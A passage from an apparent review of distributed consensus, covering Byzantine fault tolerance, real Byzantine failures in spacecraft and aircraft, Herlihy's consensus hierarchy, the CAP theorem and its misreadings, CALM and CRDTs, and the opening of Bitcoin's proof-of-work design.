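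Much of the improvement came from avoiding signatures. A signature took 43 milliseconds to compute on a typical machine of the time. A message authentication code, a kind of checksum made with a key shared by the sender and recipient, took about 10 microseconds. Such a code can't prove anything to a third party, so PBFT still uses signatures when it changes leaders.

All these measurements come from a quiet network with one client and no faults. The software that Castro and Liskov tested didn't yet include the change of leader. Four replicas are also about the easiest case, because every replica sends a message to every other in two of the phases, so the number of messages grows with the square of n.

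### Trusted hardware

A designer can return to 2f + 1 replicas by restricting what a faulty process can do. For example, each replica can contain a small tamper-proof chip that signs and numbers its messages. The chip never uses a number twice, and the other replicas process each sender's messages in order, without gaps. A faulty replica can still send nonsense or nothing, but it can't send Madrid and Paris different messages numbered 7. It also can't hide an earlier message from a new leader, because the new leader would see a gap in the numbers.

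| Design | Replicas | Quorum | Two quorums share at least | Why that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxos, for crashes | 2f + 1 | f + 1 | 1 replica | It reports truthfully |
| PBFT | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 | f + 1 replicas | At least one of them works |
| With trusted chips | 2f + 1 | f + 1 | 1 replica | It can't contradict itself unnoticed |

In 2007, Byung-Gon Chun and colleagues proposed a component of this kind, a log that a process can add to but not rewrite. MinBFT, a protocol that Giuliana Veronese and colleagues published in 2013, needs only a counter. The bank would need three machines instead of four, but its safety would depend on the chips. If an attacker extracted the key from one of them or reset its counter, that replica could again send Madrid and Paris conflicting messages, which three replicas are too few to withstand.

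### Are Byzantine faults too rare to matter?

Documented cases show that Byzantine faults can occur in real components without malice, though many engineers have thought them too rare to justify the extra computers. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes a case from 13 May 2008, when crews were loading fuel into a space shuttle for mission STS-124. One of the shuttle's four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second one disagreed with all the rest, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed with each other.

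All four computers were working correctly, but a diode had cracked in a unit that passed data to them, and some of the electrical pulses it sent became too short. A computer could read these pulses only if its receiver was sensitive enough. As the crack widened, one receiver after another began to miss bits, so the computers no longer had the same data. Years earlier, in a laboratory, a technician had fitted the wrong resistors to a data cable, and the reflected signals had split the four computers two against two.

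NASA points out that the shuttle's four computers were enough to tolerate a Byzantine fault, but the software didn't handle it correctly. Tolerating f such faults requires at least 3f + 1 processors and a protocol that uses them.

NASA also describes experiments on TTP/C, a network developed for cars and later used in aircraft. Researchers bombarded one of its chips with heavy ions, and the whole system failed in several of many thousands of runs. The damaged chip would send a message slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted it, those with slow clocks rejected it, and the two groups stopped communicating. One remedy is a central guardian, a device that blocks badly timed messages. Like the chips in MinBFT, it helps only if it doesn't fail undetectably itself.

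*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) reports a series of control-system incidents in airline service that nearly led to the grounding of a type of large airliner.

These cases prove that the faults happen, but not how often. Even rare faults matter in aircraft, because regulators want a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A fault that occurs once in a million hours is a thousand times too frequent. Even so, knowledge of the problem spread slowly. John Morgan, a former Boeing engineer, told Lamport in 1997 that he had come across the SRI work in 1986 and that Boeing's passenger aircraft took it into account as a result. He said the people working on Boeing's military aircraft and on the space station still didn't understand the problem in the early 1990s.

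The objection is stronger for a company that runs all its replicas itself. The bound of f faults assumes that replicas fail independently, but a bug in shared software can affect them all at once. Castro and Liskov suggest running different programs on different replicas, but a 2020 review of their paper, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, warns that programmers tend to make similar mistakes. PBFT can mask errors that strike one replica at a time, and Castro and Liskov say it did so once while they were running their own system. Most data centers use Paxos or Raft, though, because this kind of protection has not seemed worth an extra machine and a more complicated protocol.

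### Where these protocols run

The argument from rarity fails when the replicas belong to organizations that don't trust one another, because one of them may profit from cheating. PBFT's descendants therefore run mostly in blockchains, which are shared records of transactions. Hyperledger Fabric, software for ledgers shared among known organizations, offers a variant of PBFT for ordering transactions. Facebook's engineers designed another descendant, LibraBFT, for a digital currency that the company never launched. Aptos, a blockchain that several of those engineers later founded, uses a successor to LibraBFT.

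Some recent designs deliberately tolerate fewer Byzantine faults than the theorem allows. Quentin Kniep, Jakub Sliwinski and Roger Wattenhofer published one of them, Alpenglow, for the Solana blockchain in 2025. Solana's replicas, called validators, have votes in proportion to the currency they have deposited. In Alpenglow, a block of transactions is final after one round if validators with 80% of the votes approve it. Otherwise, it needs approval from validators with 60% of the votes in each of two rounds.

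Alpenglow stays safe only if Byzantine validators hold less than 20% of the votes. After an 80% approval, at most 20% of the votes are left over. Even if the Byzantine validators switch sides, less than 40% can support anything else. That is too little for a competing decision, so the validators can skip the second round. The system can also keep going if validators with another 20% of the votes have crashed, since the remaining 60% can finish in two rounds. Its designers estimated that a block would typically become final in about 150 milliseconds, compared with almost 13 seconds under Solana's existing protocol.

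## Consensus numbers: which atomic instructions a processor needs

The protocols described so far coordinate separate computers by messages. Programs on a single computer usually communicate by reading and writing shared memory, but they also have to agree. Suppose one of the bank's computers runs a process for each branch, and the London and Madrid processes both try to withdraw 80 from a balance of 100. The memory is reliable, but either process may stall at any moment. Whether they can still reach consensus depends on what the processor can do in a single indivisible step.

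### Wait-free programs

Programmers usually protect shared data with a lock. A process takes the lock, changes the data and releases the lock, while the others wait. If the process crashes while holding the lock, they wait forever. A process that hasn't crashed can also delay the others, for example if the operating system suspends it while it holds the lock to run another program.

In *Wait-Free Synchronization*, Herlihy (1991) studied programs without this weakness. A program is wait-free if every process completes each operation in a finite number of its own steps, however slow the others are and even if they all stop. It is bounded wait-free if there is also a fixed limit on that number. Herlihy proved his impossibility results for wait-free programs and designed his algorithms to be bounded wait-free, so both the results and the algorithms hold under either definition.

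He then ranked shared objects by their consensus number. An object is a piece of shared memory together with the operations that processes can perform on it. The simplest is a register, which processes can only read and write. An object's consensus number is the largest number of processes that can reach wait-free consensus using objects of that kind and registers.

| Consensus number | Objects and instructions |
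|---|---|
| 1 | Registers |
| 2 | Test-and-set, swap, fetch-and-add, queues, stacks |
| 2m − 2 | Writing to m registers in one step (for m greater than 1) |
| Unlimited | Compare-and-swap, queues whose first item processes can read without removing it |

Programming cannot make up for a low consensus number. If a wait-free program could build a queue from registers, two processes could use that queue to reach consensus, which is impossible with registers alone. Theorists are still adding entries to the table. *The consensus number of a shift register equals its width* (2025) covers a row of bits that all move along one place when a process inserts a new one.

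### Why reads and writes are not enough

Suppose London and Madrid could reach wait-free consensus using only registers. As in the FLP proof, they must at some point reach a state in which both decisions are still possible but the next step settles the matter. Say that the decision will be 0 if London moves next and 1 if Madrid does. There are three cases:

- London is about to read. Reading leaves no trace in memory, so if London reads and then stops, Madrid carries on as if London had never moved and decides on 1. But London moved first, so the decision should be 0. The same argument applies if Madrid is the one about to read.
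- They are about to write to different registers. The memory ends up the same whichever writes first, so nothing afterwards can depend on the order.
- They are about to write to the same register. If Madrid writes first and London then overwrites it, London cannot tell that Madrid wrote anything. Running alone, London decides on 0, although Madrid moved first.

Test-and-set solves consensus for two processes. It sets a location to 1 and returns the previous value in one atomic step. Each process writes its proposal in its own register and then performs test-and-set on a location that starts at 0. The process that gets 0 back was first and decides on its own proposal. The other gets 1 and adopts the first process's proposal, which is already in that process's register.

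With three processes, a loser learns that it was too late but not which of the other two won, and no cleverer scheme avoids this problem. Suppose again that London's next step leads to 0 and Madrid's to 1, and that both are about to perform test-and-set on the same location. The location will contain 1 whether London goes first and Madrid follows, or Madrid goes alone. If both then stop, Rome finds the same memory in either case, but it must decide 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Fetch-and-add, which adds a number to a location and returns the old value, fails for a similar reason. If London adds 2 and Madrid adds 3, Rome can see that the total has risen by 5 but not who went first.

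### Compare-and-swap

Compare-and-swap takes a location, an expected value and a new value. If the location contains the expected value, the instruction replaces it with the new one. Otherwise it changes nothing. In both cases it returns what it found. Any number of processes can then reach consensus by running this short program, where the location r starts empty:

```
decide(proposal):
    found = compare_and_swap(r, empty, proposal)
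    if found is empty, return proposal
    otherwise, return found
```

If London goes first, it finds r empty and stores "London first". When Madrid and Rome make their own attempts, they find "London first", leave it in place and adopt it. No process waits for another, and r never changes again. Aspnes's *The wait-free hierarchy* describes the top level of the table by this property: the first write-like operation wins.

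Queues show how small the difference can be. In an ordinary queue, a process can see the first item only by removing it, which hides it from later processes. If processes can read the first item without removing it, each can add its proposal to a queue that starts empty and then decide on the proposal at the front.

### Building everything else from consensus

Herlihy also proved that an object with consensus number n or more is universal for n processes, meaning that they can use it to build a wait-free version of any other object. His construction keeps a list of all the operations that processes have performed, much like the log in Paxos. To withdraw money, a process does the following:

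1. It announces its withdrawal in shared memory, where the others can see it.
2. It looks for the end of the list and proposes an operation for the next position. The positions belong to the processes in rotation. If the next position is Rome's and Rome has announced an operation that isn't on the list yet, the process proposes Rome's operation. Otherwise it proposes its own.
3. A consensus object chooses one of the proposals. The process adds the chosen operation to the list with the resulting balance, and repeats step 2 until its own withdrawal is on the list.

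Because of the rotation, a process needs at most n + 1 attempts. If Rome stalls just after announcing its withdrawal, the other processes complete it. Without this help, the construction would only be lock-free, meaning some process always makes progress but a particular one may fail at every attempt.

Herlihy's construction served as a proof rather than a recommended implementation. The number of list entries it must store grows with the cube of n, and Herlihy acknowledged that little was known about practical methods. But the impossibility results had identified what a machine lacked, and the construction showed what the machine could do once that was added.

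### Did the hierarchy decide hardware design?

IBM introduced compare-and-swap in February 1973, according to Clemson University's *Synchronization Instructions*, more than fifteen years before Herlihy published the first version of his paper in 1988. These dates are evidence against the claim, which researchers sometimes make, that modern processors have the instruction because of Herlihy's hierarchy.

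IBM had practical reasons for providing compare-and-swap. Its patent, *Shared data controlled by a plurality of users*, describes a program that reads shared data, works on it, and uses compare-and-swap to write the result back. *cs system call on RS/6000* (Auslander, 1990), a message to other programmers, explains that the same method can change linked lists without locks. It refers readers to IBM's System/370 computers, not to a theorem. *TOPLAS* (Levine, 1991), which told a newsgroup for compiler writers about Herlihy's article, describes wait-free synchronization as the kind "you typically do with atomic updates rather than atomic locks". Levine evidently expected his readers to know the technique already.

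The NYU Ultracomputer, an experimental parallel machine, relied on fetch-and-add, and IBM was taking a similar approach in its RP3 project. Allan Gottlieb and his colleagues on the Ultracomputer had conjectured that fetch-and-add was universal, but Herlihy's theorem disproved this. In *Implementation of a wait-free synchronization primitive that solves n-process consensus*, Feitelson and Rudolph (1989) responded to the 1988 version of the theorem by working out how to implement a stronger instruction.

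Herlihy's article won the Dijkstra Prize in 2003. The announcement, which Tarbox (2003) reproduces in *Herlihy wins 2003 Dijkstra Prize*, credits the article with "solid justification" for supporting compare-and-swap in hardware instead of weaker instructions such as fetch-and-add. This is a weaker claim than saying the theorem caused the choice, and the announcement names no processor whose designers changed their plans. Motorola and Intel also adopted compare-and-swap, while MIPS, PowerPC and ARM processors use a pair of instructions for the same purpose. The theorem may have encouraged some of these designers, who also had IBM's example to follow.

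### The engineers who wanted to avoid test-and-set

The evidence that theory changed a machine is clearer for a different result. Lamport recalls that soon after he joined Digital Equipment Corporation in 1985, engineers at its Western Research Laboratory were building a computer with several processors. They hoped to avoid adding special synchronization instructions, so they asked him how efficiently processes could achieve mutual exclusion using only reads and writes. They expected processes to compete for the same resource only rarely, so they were interested in the efficiency when no other process was competing.

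Lamport worked out the smallest possible number of operations and found an algorithm that achieved it. The engineers decided it was too slow and gave the machine a test-and-set instruction. Since the algorithm was optimal, they had no reason to wait for a better one. Lamport found it remarkable that nobody had looked for algorithms that were fast when processes weren't competing in the twenty years since Dijkstra posed the mutual exclusion problem.

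The engineers based their choice on the resources each option required, not on consensus numbers. Test-and-set is only on the second level of the hierarchy, and registers are enough to build a lock, though not a wait-free program. Lynch explains that with only reads and writes, mutual exclusion among n processes also requires at least n shared variables, however many values each can hold. This is because a process has to write a warning to the others before it enters its critical section, and another process can overwrite that warning. With a sufficiently powerful form of test-and-set, one variable is enough.

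### Weak instructions on the same location

A program on a real computer can apply different instructions to the same memory location. *A Complexity-Based Hierarchy for Multiprocessor Synchronization* (Ellen, Gelashvili and colleagues, 2016) points out that the consensus hierarchy instead treats each instruction as part of a separate object. The hierarchy seems to imply that a processor needs at least one instruction with an unlimited consensus number, but this depends on that assumption. So do earlier proofs that, for a large class of objects, combining weak ones doesn't help.

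Their first example uses two instructions with consensus number 2. One is a fetch-and-add that always adds 2. The other is a slightly unusual test-and-set, which changes the location to 1 only if it contains 0. The location starts at 0. Processes that propose 0 use fetch-and-add, and those that propose 1 use test-and-set:

| Process | Proposes | Instruction | Value returned | Value afterwards | Decides |
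|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1 | test-and-set | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Madrid | 0 | fetch-and-add | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rome | 1 | test-and-set | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The first process determines whether the number is odd or even from then on. If London had proposed 0, the number would have become 2, and no later step could have made it odd. A process that gets an odd number back decides on 1, and one that gets a positive even number decides on 0. A process that gets 0 back was first, so it decides on its own proposal. This works for any number of processes.

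In a second example, the available instructions are reading, subtracting 1, and multiplying by n, where n is the number of processes. Objects with any two of these have consensus number 1. With all three on a single location, the n processes can agree on 0 or 1. The location starts at 1, and each process subtracts 1 if it proposes 0 or multiplies by n if it proposes 1, then reads the result. If a subtraction comes first, the number becomes 0 and can never be positive again. If a multiplication comes first, the number becomes n, and the other n − 1 processes cannot reduce it to 0. Each process therefore decides 1 if it reads a positive number and 0 otherwise.

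Ellen and colleagues concluded that the hierarchy "collapses" when applied to instructions. They proposed ranking sets of instructions by how many memory locations n processes need in order to agree on one of n values. They required only that a process reach a decision when it runs alone for long enough. Compare-and-swap needs one location, while reading and writing need n.

This ranking has practical limits too. Reading and adding also need only one location, but Ellen and colleagues' method stores n counters as the digits of a single number. For 16 processes, that number could be 90 bits long, too long for an ordinary 64-bit memory word.

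Randomization undermines the hierarchy in a different way. Herlihy pointed out in 1991 that registers become universal if a program only has to finish in a finite expected number of steps. As with Ben-Or's protocol, the processes are no longer guaranteed to finish in every run. Because n processes still need at least n registers, a designer may prefer compare-and-swap, which needs fewer shared objects.

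### Lock-free programs in practice

Programmers have also largely done without wait-freedom. *Are Lock-Free Concurrent Algorithms Practically Wait-Free?* (Alistarh, Censor-Hillel and Shavit, 2013) reports that most commercial programs that avoid locks are only lock-free, not wait-free. Typically, a process reads the shared data, computes a new version and tries to install it with compare-and-swap, starting again if another process has changed the data in the meantime. Wait-free programs also need a way for processes to help one another, which makes them more complicated and often slower.

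In theory, London could keep restarting forever while Madrid keeps succeeding, but only if the scheduler, which chooses the process that runs next, keeps interrupting London partway through its update. Alistarh and colleagues assume instead that every working process has at least a fixed chance of taking the next step. Suppose four processes each have a chance of 1/4, and London needs three steps in a row to complete its update. London gets the next three steps with probability 1/64, so it will almost certainly get three in a row eventually. More generally, if some process always finishes within a fixed number of steps, every working process finishes with probability 1.

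Since this argument allows extremely long waits, Alistarh and colleagues also calculated averages for the common case in which each of n processes is equally likely to go next. If an operation takes q steps to prepare and s steps to read the data and try to install a change, the average number of steps between completed operations grows no faster than q + s√n. The average wait between a particular process's completed operations is n times the average for the whole system.

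These findings remove the need for the helping step in many programs, but not the need for compare-and-swap, because Herlihy's impossibility results apply to lock-free programs too. The findings also don't guarantee that an operation will finish by a deadline, which a flight computer would need.

Alistarh and colleagues claim only that their measurements of real schedulers look roughly random over long periods, not that the schedulers choose at random. *Fast Concurrent Primitives Despite Contention* (2026) objects that random choice is a poor description of processors working in parallel. If a scheduler picks among 100 processors at random, it will usually pick one of them twice within the first dozen or so choices. That processor can't carry out both instructions at once, so only about a dozen processors would be working at any moment, whereas a real machine can keep nearly all of them busy.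 Programmers had noticed that lock-free programs seldom leave a process behind before anyone had a model of why, so the objection weakens the explanation more than the observation.

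## The CAP theorem and the "pick two of three" slogan

Registers are at the bottom of Herlihy's hierarchy, but in his model every process can always reach them. A bank with computers in several cities has to imitate a register with copies that exchange messages, and those messages may not arrive. The CAP theorem limits what the bank can promise when messages are lost. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, and many programmers know the theorem only by the slogan "pick two of three".

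Eric Brewer, a professor at Berkeley and chief scientist of the search company Inktomi, proposed the idea as a conjecture in an invited talk in July 2000. In the mid-1990s, he and his colleagues had been building search engines and other large web services. Revenue and contracts depended on these services staying up, so the team often chose to answer requests from copies of data that might be out of date. Database specialists were reluctant to give up their usual guarantees, and Brewer has said he stated the trade-off to justify exploring a wider range of designs. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) traces the same trade-off back to work from the 1970s.

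### The theorem and its proof

Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, turned the conjecture into a theorem about a single register. They defined the three terms as follows:

- **Consistency** means linearizability. Every read and write must appear to happen at a single instant, as if one computer handled all requests one at a time. A read that begins after a write has finished must return the value written, or a later one.
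- **Availability** means that every request to a working process eventually gets a response. There is no time limit, but there are no exceptions either.
- **A partition** splits the network into groups and loses all messages between them. To tolerate partitions, a system must keep its other two guarantees however many messages the network loses.

The CAP theorem states that no algorithm in an asynchronous network can guarantee both consistency and availability if messages may be lost. It differs from FLP, which concerns the harder task of consensus on a network that loses no messages.

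The proof needs only two processes and one write. Suppose London and Madrid each have a copy of a balance of 100, and the network loses every message between them. A customer withdraws 80 in London, which writes a new balance of 20. London has to confirm the write without hearing from Madrid, because availability requires a response. Afterwards, a customer reads the balance in Madrid. Madrid has received nothing, so it can't distinguish this run from one in which nobody withdrew money and the correct answer is 100. It must respond, so it answers 100. But the write of 20 has already finished, so the answer violates linearizability.

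In an asynchronous network, this can happen even if no message is lost. Madrid cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one, so it must eventually answer in either case. The network can delay London's messages until Madrid has answered and then deliver them all. A designer therefore can't promise that the system will always be available and that it will be consistent whenever no messages are lost.

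Clocks remove this second problem but not the first. Suppose every message either arrives within a known time or is lost. Gilbert and Lynch describe a system in which one process holds the master copy and the others request the current value from it. If no reply arrives within the time allowed for a round trip, a message must have been lost, so the requesting process answers from its own latest copy. This system gives outdated answers only when the network loses messages. If the processes also keep resending their updates, consistency returns within a fixed time after the network recovers.

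### Where the slogan goes wrong

"Pick two" implies three kinds of system, usually labelled CA, CP and AP after the properties they keep. But consistency and availability describe what a system does, whereas partition tolerance describes the network faults it may face. Kleppmann recommends saying that an algorithm "assumes that partitions may occur", not that it provides tolerance. Partitions can still occur in a real network even if the designer leaves them out of the system model. Hale, in *You Can't Sacrifice Partition Tolerance* (2010), therefore concluded that developers who advertised their databases as CA had not understood the theorem.

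The theorem requires a system to sacrifice consistency or availability only during a partition, but the slogan also makes the sacrifice sound permanent. A system with adequate clocks can offer both the rest of the time. Brewer made this point in 2012, when he wrote that "two of three" had always been misleading. He added that all three properties come in degrees. For example, a service can answer 99.9% of requests, and its data can be a minute or a day old.

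Kleppmann objects that this contradicts the formal theorem, in which an algorithm either guarantees a property or doesn't. He is right about the theorem, but that makes Brewer's practical advice easier to defend, because the proof rules out only the combination of perfect consistency and perfect availability. Gilbert and Lynch (2012), in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, give the example of an airline that accepts old data while a plane is mostly empty and requires fresher data as the seats fill up.

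A system can also have fewer than two of the properties. Yahoo's PNUTS database had a master copy of each record and sent changes to the other copies later. Users could read from any copy, so they sometimes got old data. If a partition cut off the master, users elsewhere couldn't update the record. PNUTS was therefore neither consistent nor available by Gilbert and Lynch's definitions, but it worked well enough for Yahoo's web pages.

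Much of the confusion comes from the word "available". In the theorem, even a process cut off from all the others must give a correct kind of answer. Paxos doesn't meet this requirement, because a minority of processes can't decide anything. Customers who can reach the majority may still notice no interruption. *Spanner Stretches the CAP Theorem*, a trade-press column in DBTA, defines availability as staying online when a minority of machines fail. Alharbi's lecture slides, *CAP Twelve Years Later*, define it as a response to every request about whether it "was successful or failed". The impossibility doesn't hold under either definition, because Paxos meets the first while staying consistent, and a process could meet the second by refusing every request.

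### One account, three operations

A system can make different choices for different operations on the same data. Brewer's example is a cash machine that has lost contact with the bank. The bank's rule is that a balance must not fall below zero.

| Operation | During a partition | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The machine accepts it | None, since deposits add up to the same total in any order |
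| Balance check | The machine shows its latest figure | The figure may be old |
| Withdrawal | The machine pays out up to a limit | The account may be overdrawn |

A disconnected cash machine could refuse withdrawals until the connection returns, but the bank would lose business. Suppose instead that each disconnected machine lets a customer withdraw up to $200. A customer with $300 in the account can then take out $400 by visiting two machines. When the machines reconnect, the bank combines their records, finds a balance of −$100, and asks for the money back, perhaps with a fee. With m disconnected machines and a limit of k, a customer can take at most m × k, so the bank can calculate its maximum loss in advance.

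This works because the bank knows which rule a withdrawal can break and how to repair the damage. Brewer warns that programmers who give up consistency must list all such rules and check every operation against them. In a consistent system, most rules hold even if nobody has written them down.

### How the slogan justified weak guarantees

In the years after Brewer's talk, companies built many databases that spread data over large numbers of machines and dropped some traditional guarantees. People called them NoSQL databases, after the query language that many of them did without. Their supporters relied heavily on CAP. They usually argued that designers of large systems must expect partitions and customers demand availability, so designers have to give up consistency. Nygard (2012), in *Exploiting Loopholes in CAP*, nicknamed CAP the "Theorem that Shipped 1,000 Launches", and Braun (2013)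 remarked that anyone who had listened to a NoSQL talk had probably come across it.

Daniel Abadi, a database researcher then at Yale, pointed out that CAP could explain outdated answers only during partitions, but these databases returned them every day. He thought the main reason was speed. The databases supplied data for web pages, and studies had found that a delay of even 100 milliseconds could drive visitors away. A single round trip to check that copies of a record on different continents match can take tens of milliseconds or more.

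Many of these databases let the operator choose how many copies each read or write waits for. With three copies, if every write waits for two and every read consults two, each read reaches at least one copy with the latest write. If reads and writes each wait for only one copy, the system is faster, but a read can miss the latest write. Jun Rao, Eugene Shekita and Sandeep Tata compared the two settings for reads in Cassandra, a database from Facebook, and found that reading from two copies could take four times as long as reading from one, or more.

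Abadi's best evidence was PNUTS, which blocked updates during a partition but allowed reads of out-of-date data even when there was no partition. If its designers had weakened consistency because of partitions, they would have kept the database available during them. His case is weaker for Cassandra and Amazon's Dynamo. Both contained code for merging copies that had diverged during a partition, so their designers had evidently thought about partitions.

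He proposed a longer acronym, PACELC. If there is a partition (P), the system must choose between availability (A) and consistency (C); else (E), it must choose between low latency (L) and consistency (C). In their original default settings, Dynamo and Cassandra were PA/EL and PNUTS was PC/EL. *NoSQL Databases* (2020), a survey, notes that a formal proof of PACELC has since appeared. Brooker (2014), the Amazon engineer who complained about misreadings of FLP, thought CAP was less useful for teaching than its popularity suggested. He wanted an equally snappy replacement with "fewer subtle edges", and considered PACELC.

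### Adding a deadline

Kleppmann found a problem in the theorem itself. Its definition of availability sets no time limit on responses, so a process can wait for a partition to end, give the correct answer, and still count as available. The theorem therefore rules something out only if a partition may last forever. In that case, an update made on one side never reaches the other, so even eventual consistency is impossible. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that weakening consistency makes availability achievable. To show a difference, Kleppmann had to require a response in every run but judge consistency only in runs where all messages eventually arrive. Under those rules, an available system can guarantee that its copies will converge, but it can't guarantee linearizability.

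He considered this result correct but not very interesting. The proof is more useful when there is a deadline. If Madrid must answer within a second and the partition lasts a minute, Madrid has to answer without hearing from London, so the same argument applies. Brewer likewise described a partition in practical terms as a timeout, after which a program must either cancel the operation or risk inconsistency.

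Kleppmann therefore suggested asking how response times depend on the network delay d. Theorists had worked out most of the limits before CAP:

| Guarantee | What users can rely on | Fastest possible write | Fastest possible read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Every read reflects all writes that have finished | Proportional to d | Proportional to d |
| Sequential consistency | Everyone sees the same order of operations, possibly late | Proportional to d | Independent of d |
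| Causal consistency | Nobody sees an effect before its cause | Independent of d | Independent of d |

In the second row, a designer can make writes fast instead of reads, but the read and write times must add up to at least d. Causal consistency, with copies that eventually converge, is the strongest guarantee that never requires waiting for the network. It would suit a phone calendar, which has to accept new appointments even when the phone has no connection.

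### Spanner

Google's Spanner database keeps data consistent across the world, and its users treat it as always available. In *Spanner, TrueTime and the CAP Theorem* (2017), Brewer, by then a vice president at Google, concluded that Spanner is technically not a CA system, which the theorem rules out, but is one in effect. Spanner uses Paxos, so during a partition the minority side stops and the system gives up availability. But its measured availability was above 99.999%, or less than about five minutes of downtime a year. Chubby, Google's lock service, had reached 99.99958%, counting only outages of 30 seconds or more.

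Network problems caused only 7.6% of Spanner's recorded incidents. Users' mistakes, such as overloading the database, caused 52.5%, and software bugs caused 13.3%. These percentages don't reflect severity, and many of the incidents interrupted nothing. But the two largest outages came from bugs that hit every copy of a database at once, and no large outage came from the network.

Many people credited Spanner's availability to TrueTime, Google's system of synchronized clocks. Brewer says that TrueTime contributes little to availability and that the network matters much more. Google owns the routers and cables that connect its data centers, and typically gives each center at least three independent fiber links. Google avoided the theorem's practical consequences by making partitions rare, which few companies could afford to do, and by accepting slightly less than perfect availability. Brewer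 discloses that he works for Google and likes Spanner, and the figures come from Google.

Chubby became so reliable that, starting in 2009, its operators occasionally shut it down to find out which other systems would break.

### Programs that need no coordination

CAP shows that a register can't have both properties, but many programs need less than a register. In *Keeping CALM*, Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) explain which programs can run without coordination, meaning that no machine has to wait for the others to agree. They compare deadlock detection with garbage collection. In a deadlock, transactions wait for one another in a circle. Each machine has a record of some of the waiting transactions, and the machines share these records. As soon as one machine finds a full circle, it can report a deadlock, because learning about more waiting transactions won't break the circle. In garbage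 collection, a machine deletes data that nothing refers to. More information can change the answer, because another machine may have a reference, so the machine has to check with all the others before it deletes anything.

The difference is monotonicity. A program P is monotonic if adding to its input never removes anything from its output, so that P(S) ⊆ P(T) whenever S ⊆ T. The CALM theorem (for "consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Hellerstein conjectured this in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues proved it for a class of database programs.

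Hellerstein and Alvaro write that monotonic programs can have all three CAP properties at once. This doesn't contradict Gilbert and Lynch, because Hellerstein and Alvaro use "consistent" to mean that the final result doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. A program that is consistent in this sense can still give an outdated answer in the meantime, which linearizability forbids.

Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, package the idea for programmers. Suppose London and Madrid both count deposits during a partition. Each stores a separate total for each city:

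| | London's total | Madrid's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| London's copy | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Madrid's copy | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Either copy after merging | 50 | 30 | 80 |

To merge, each process takes the larger of the two figures in every column. Repeated or reordered messages don't affect the final totals, because the totals only grow. The bank can count withdrawals in the same way, and both copies will reach the same balance. But the method can't keep that balance above zero. "There is enough money" is not a monotonic conclusion, because a withdrawal in the other city can make it false. The bank still needs coordination to prevent two branches from paying out the same money.

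A shopping cart shows how much coordination a designer can avoid. Amazon merged diverging copies of a cart by keeping every item found in either, so deleted items sometimes came back. If the system instead keeps one growing set of added items and another of deleted ones, adding and deleting items needs no coordination. Checkout still does, because an update that arrives after it would be lost. In a later design, the customer's browser sends a list of all its updates with the checkout request, and each server waits until it has received every update on the list. Reclaiming the memory used by deleted items requires all the machines to agree, but they can do this in the background.

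Hellerstein and Alvaro cite Anna, a data store that avoided coordination and ran more than a hundred times faster than leading alternatives, which could spend 90% of their time waiting. But they acknowledge that their theorem gives programmers no method for finding a monotonic design, and that a complete application seldom has one. Apologizing for a mistake is sometimes more practical than coordinating to prevent it, as when a shop sells an item it has run out of and sends the customer a coupon.

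### Teaching and research since 2025

In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) writes of CALM and CAP that "the folklore outgrew the proofs." Programmers apply both theorems to systems in general, but the original CALM proof covered only a restricted class of queries, and the original CAP proof covered only a linearizable register. He proposes a common framework that also covers tasks with several acceptable outcomes.

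Hellerstein's simplest example is an election with three voters. Once two of them have voted for the same candidate, any machine that has received both votes can announce the winner, because the third vote can't change the result. If the first two votes are split, a machine can report "no majority yet" as a provisional result. To report it as final, the machine must first close the polls, which rules out outcomes that were still possible. Hellerstein argues that coordination is necessary for exactly this kind of irrevocable decision, and derives Gilbert and Lynch's theorem as a special case.

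*A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives a more general proof of CALM but argues that independence from message order belongs in the definition of "coordination-free" rather than "consistent". Judging by its title, *Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)* (2025) claims another exact boundary between guarantees that are compatible with availability and those that aren't.

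Teachers have kept the slogan but now add warnings. Alharbi presents "at most two of the three" in lecture slides and then explains why it misleads. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Beyond Consistency* recommends an extended version of PACELC for describing how systems behave during and after partitions. Some researchers still present the theorem as an obstacle to get around, as in *Circumventing the CAP Theorem with Open Æthernet* (2026). Better network hardware can make partitions rarer or easier to detect, but Madrid still can't report a withdrawal if no message about it can get through.

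## Nakamoto consensus: agreement among unknown participants

All the protocols described so far start from a list of processes. The bank chooses its computers, and each computer knows how many others there are. Bitcoin, an electronic currency that someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto announced in 2008, has no such list. Anyone can run its software under any number of names, and can stop at any time without telling the others. But its users still have to agree on the order of payments, or a customer could send the same coin to a shop in London and a shop in Madrid.

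### Why classical protocols need a list of members

A PBFT replica proceeds when 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 replicas support the same request. It can't calculate this threshold without the total number of replicas. Even a correct count does little good when one computer can join under many names. If an attacker joins four honest computers under 20 names, the attacker has 20 of the 24 votes and can get two conflicting requests approved.

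This is a Sybil attack. *Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol in Asynchronous Networks* (Pass, Seeman and shelat, 2017) cites a 2005 proof by Barak and colleagues that the problem is fundamental when anyone may join. Counting internet addresses instead of names doesn't solve it because, as *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008) points out, one person can control many addresses.

*Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) distinguishes this problem from two others: the protocol doesn't know in advance who will take part, and participants may come and go. PBFT would stop if half its members went offline, even without an attacker.

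### Proof of work and the longest chain

Bitcoin makes participants spend computing power to have a say. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random. A block contains a batch of payments, the hash of the previous block, and a number that its maker can choose freely. The other processes accept a block only if its own hash is below a target. The only known way to find such a block is to try one number after another, but anyone can check the result with a single calculation. Nakamoto adapted this "proof of work" from Adam Back's Hashcash.

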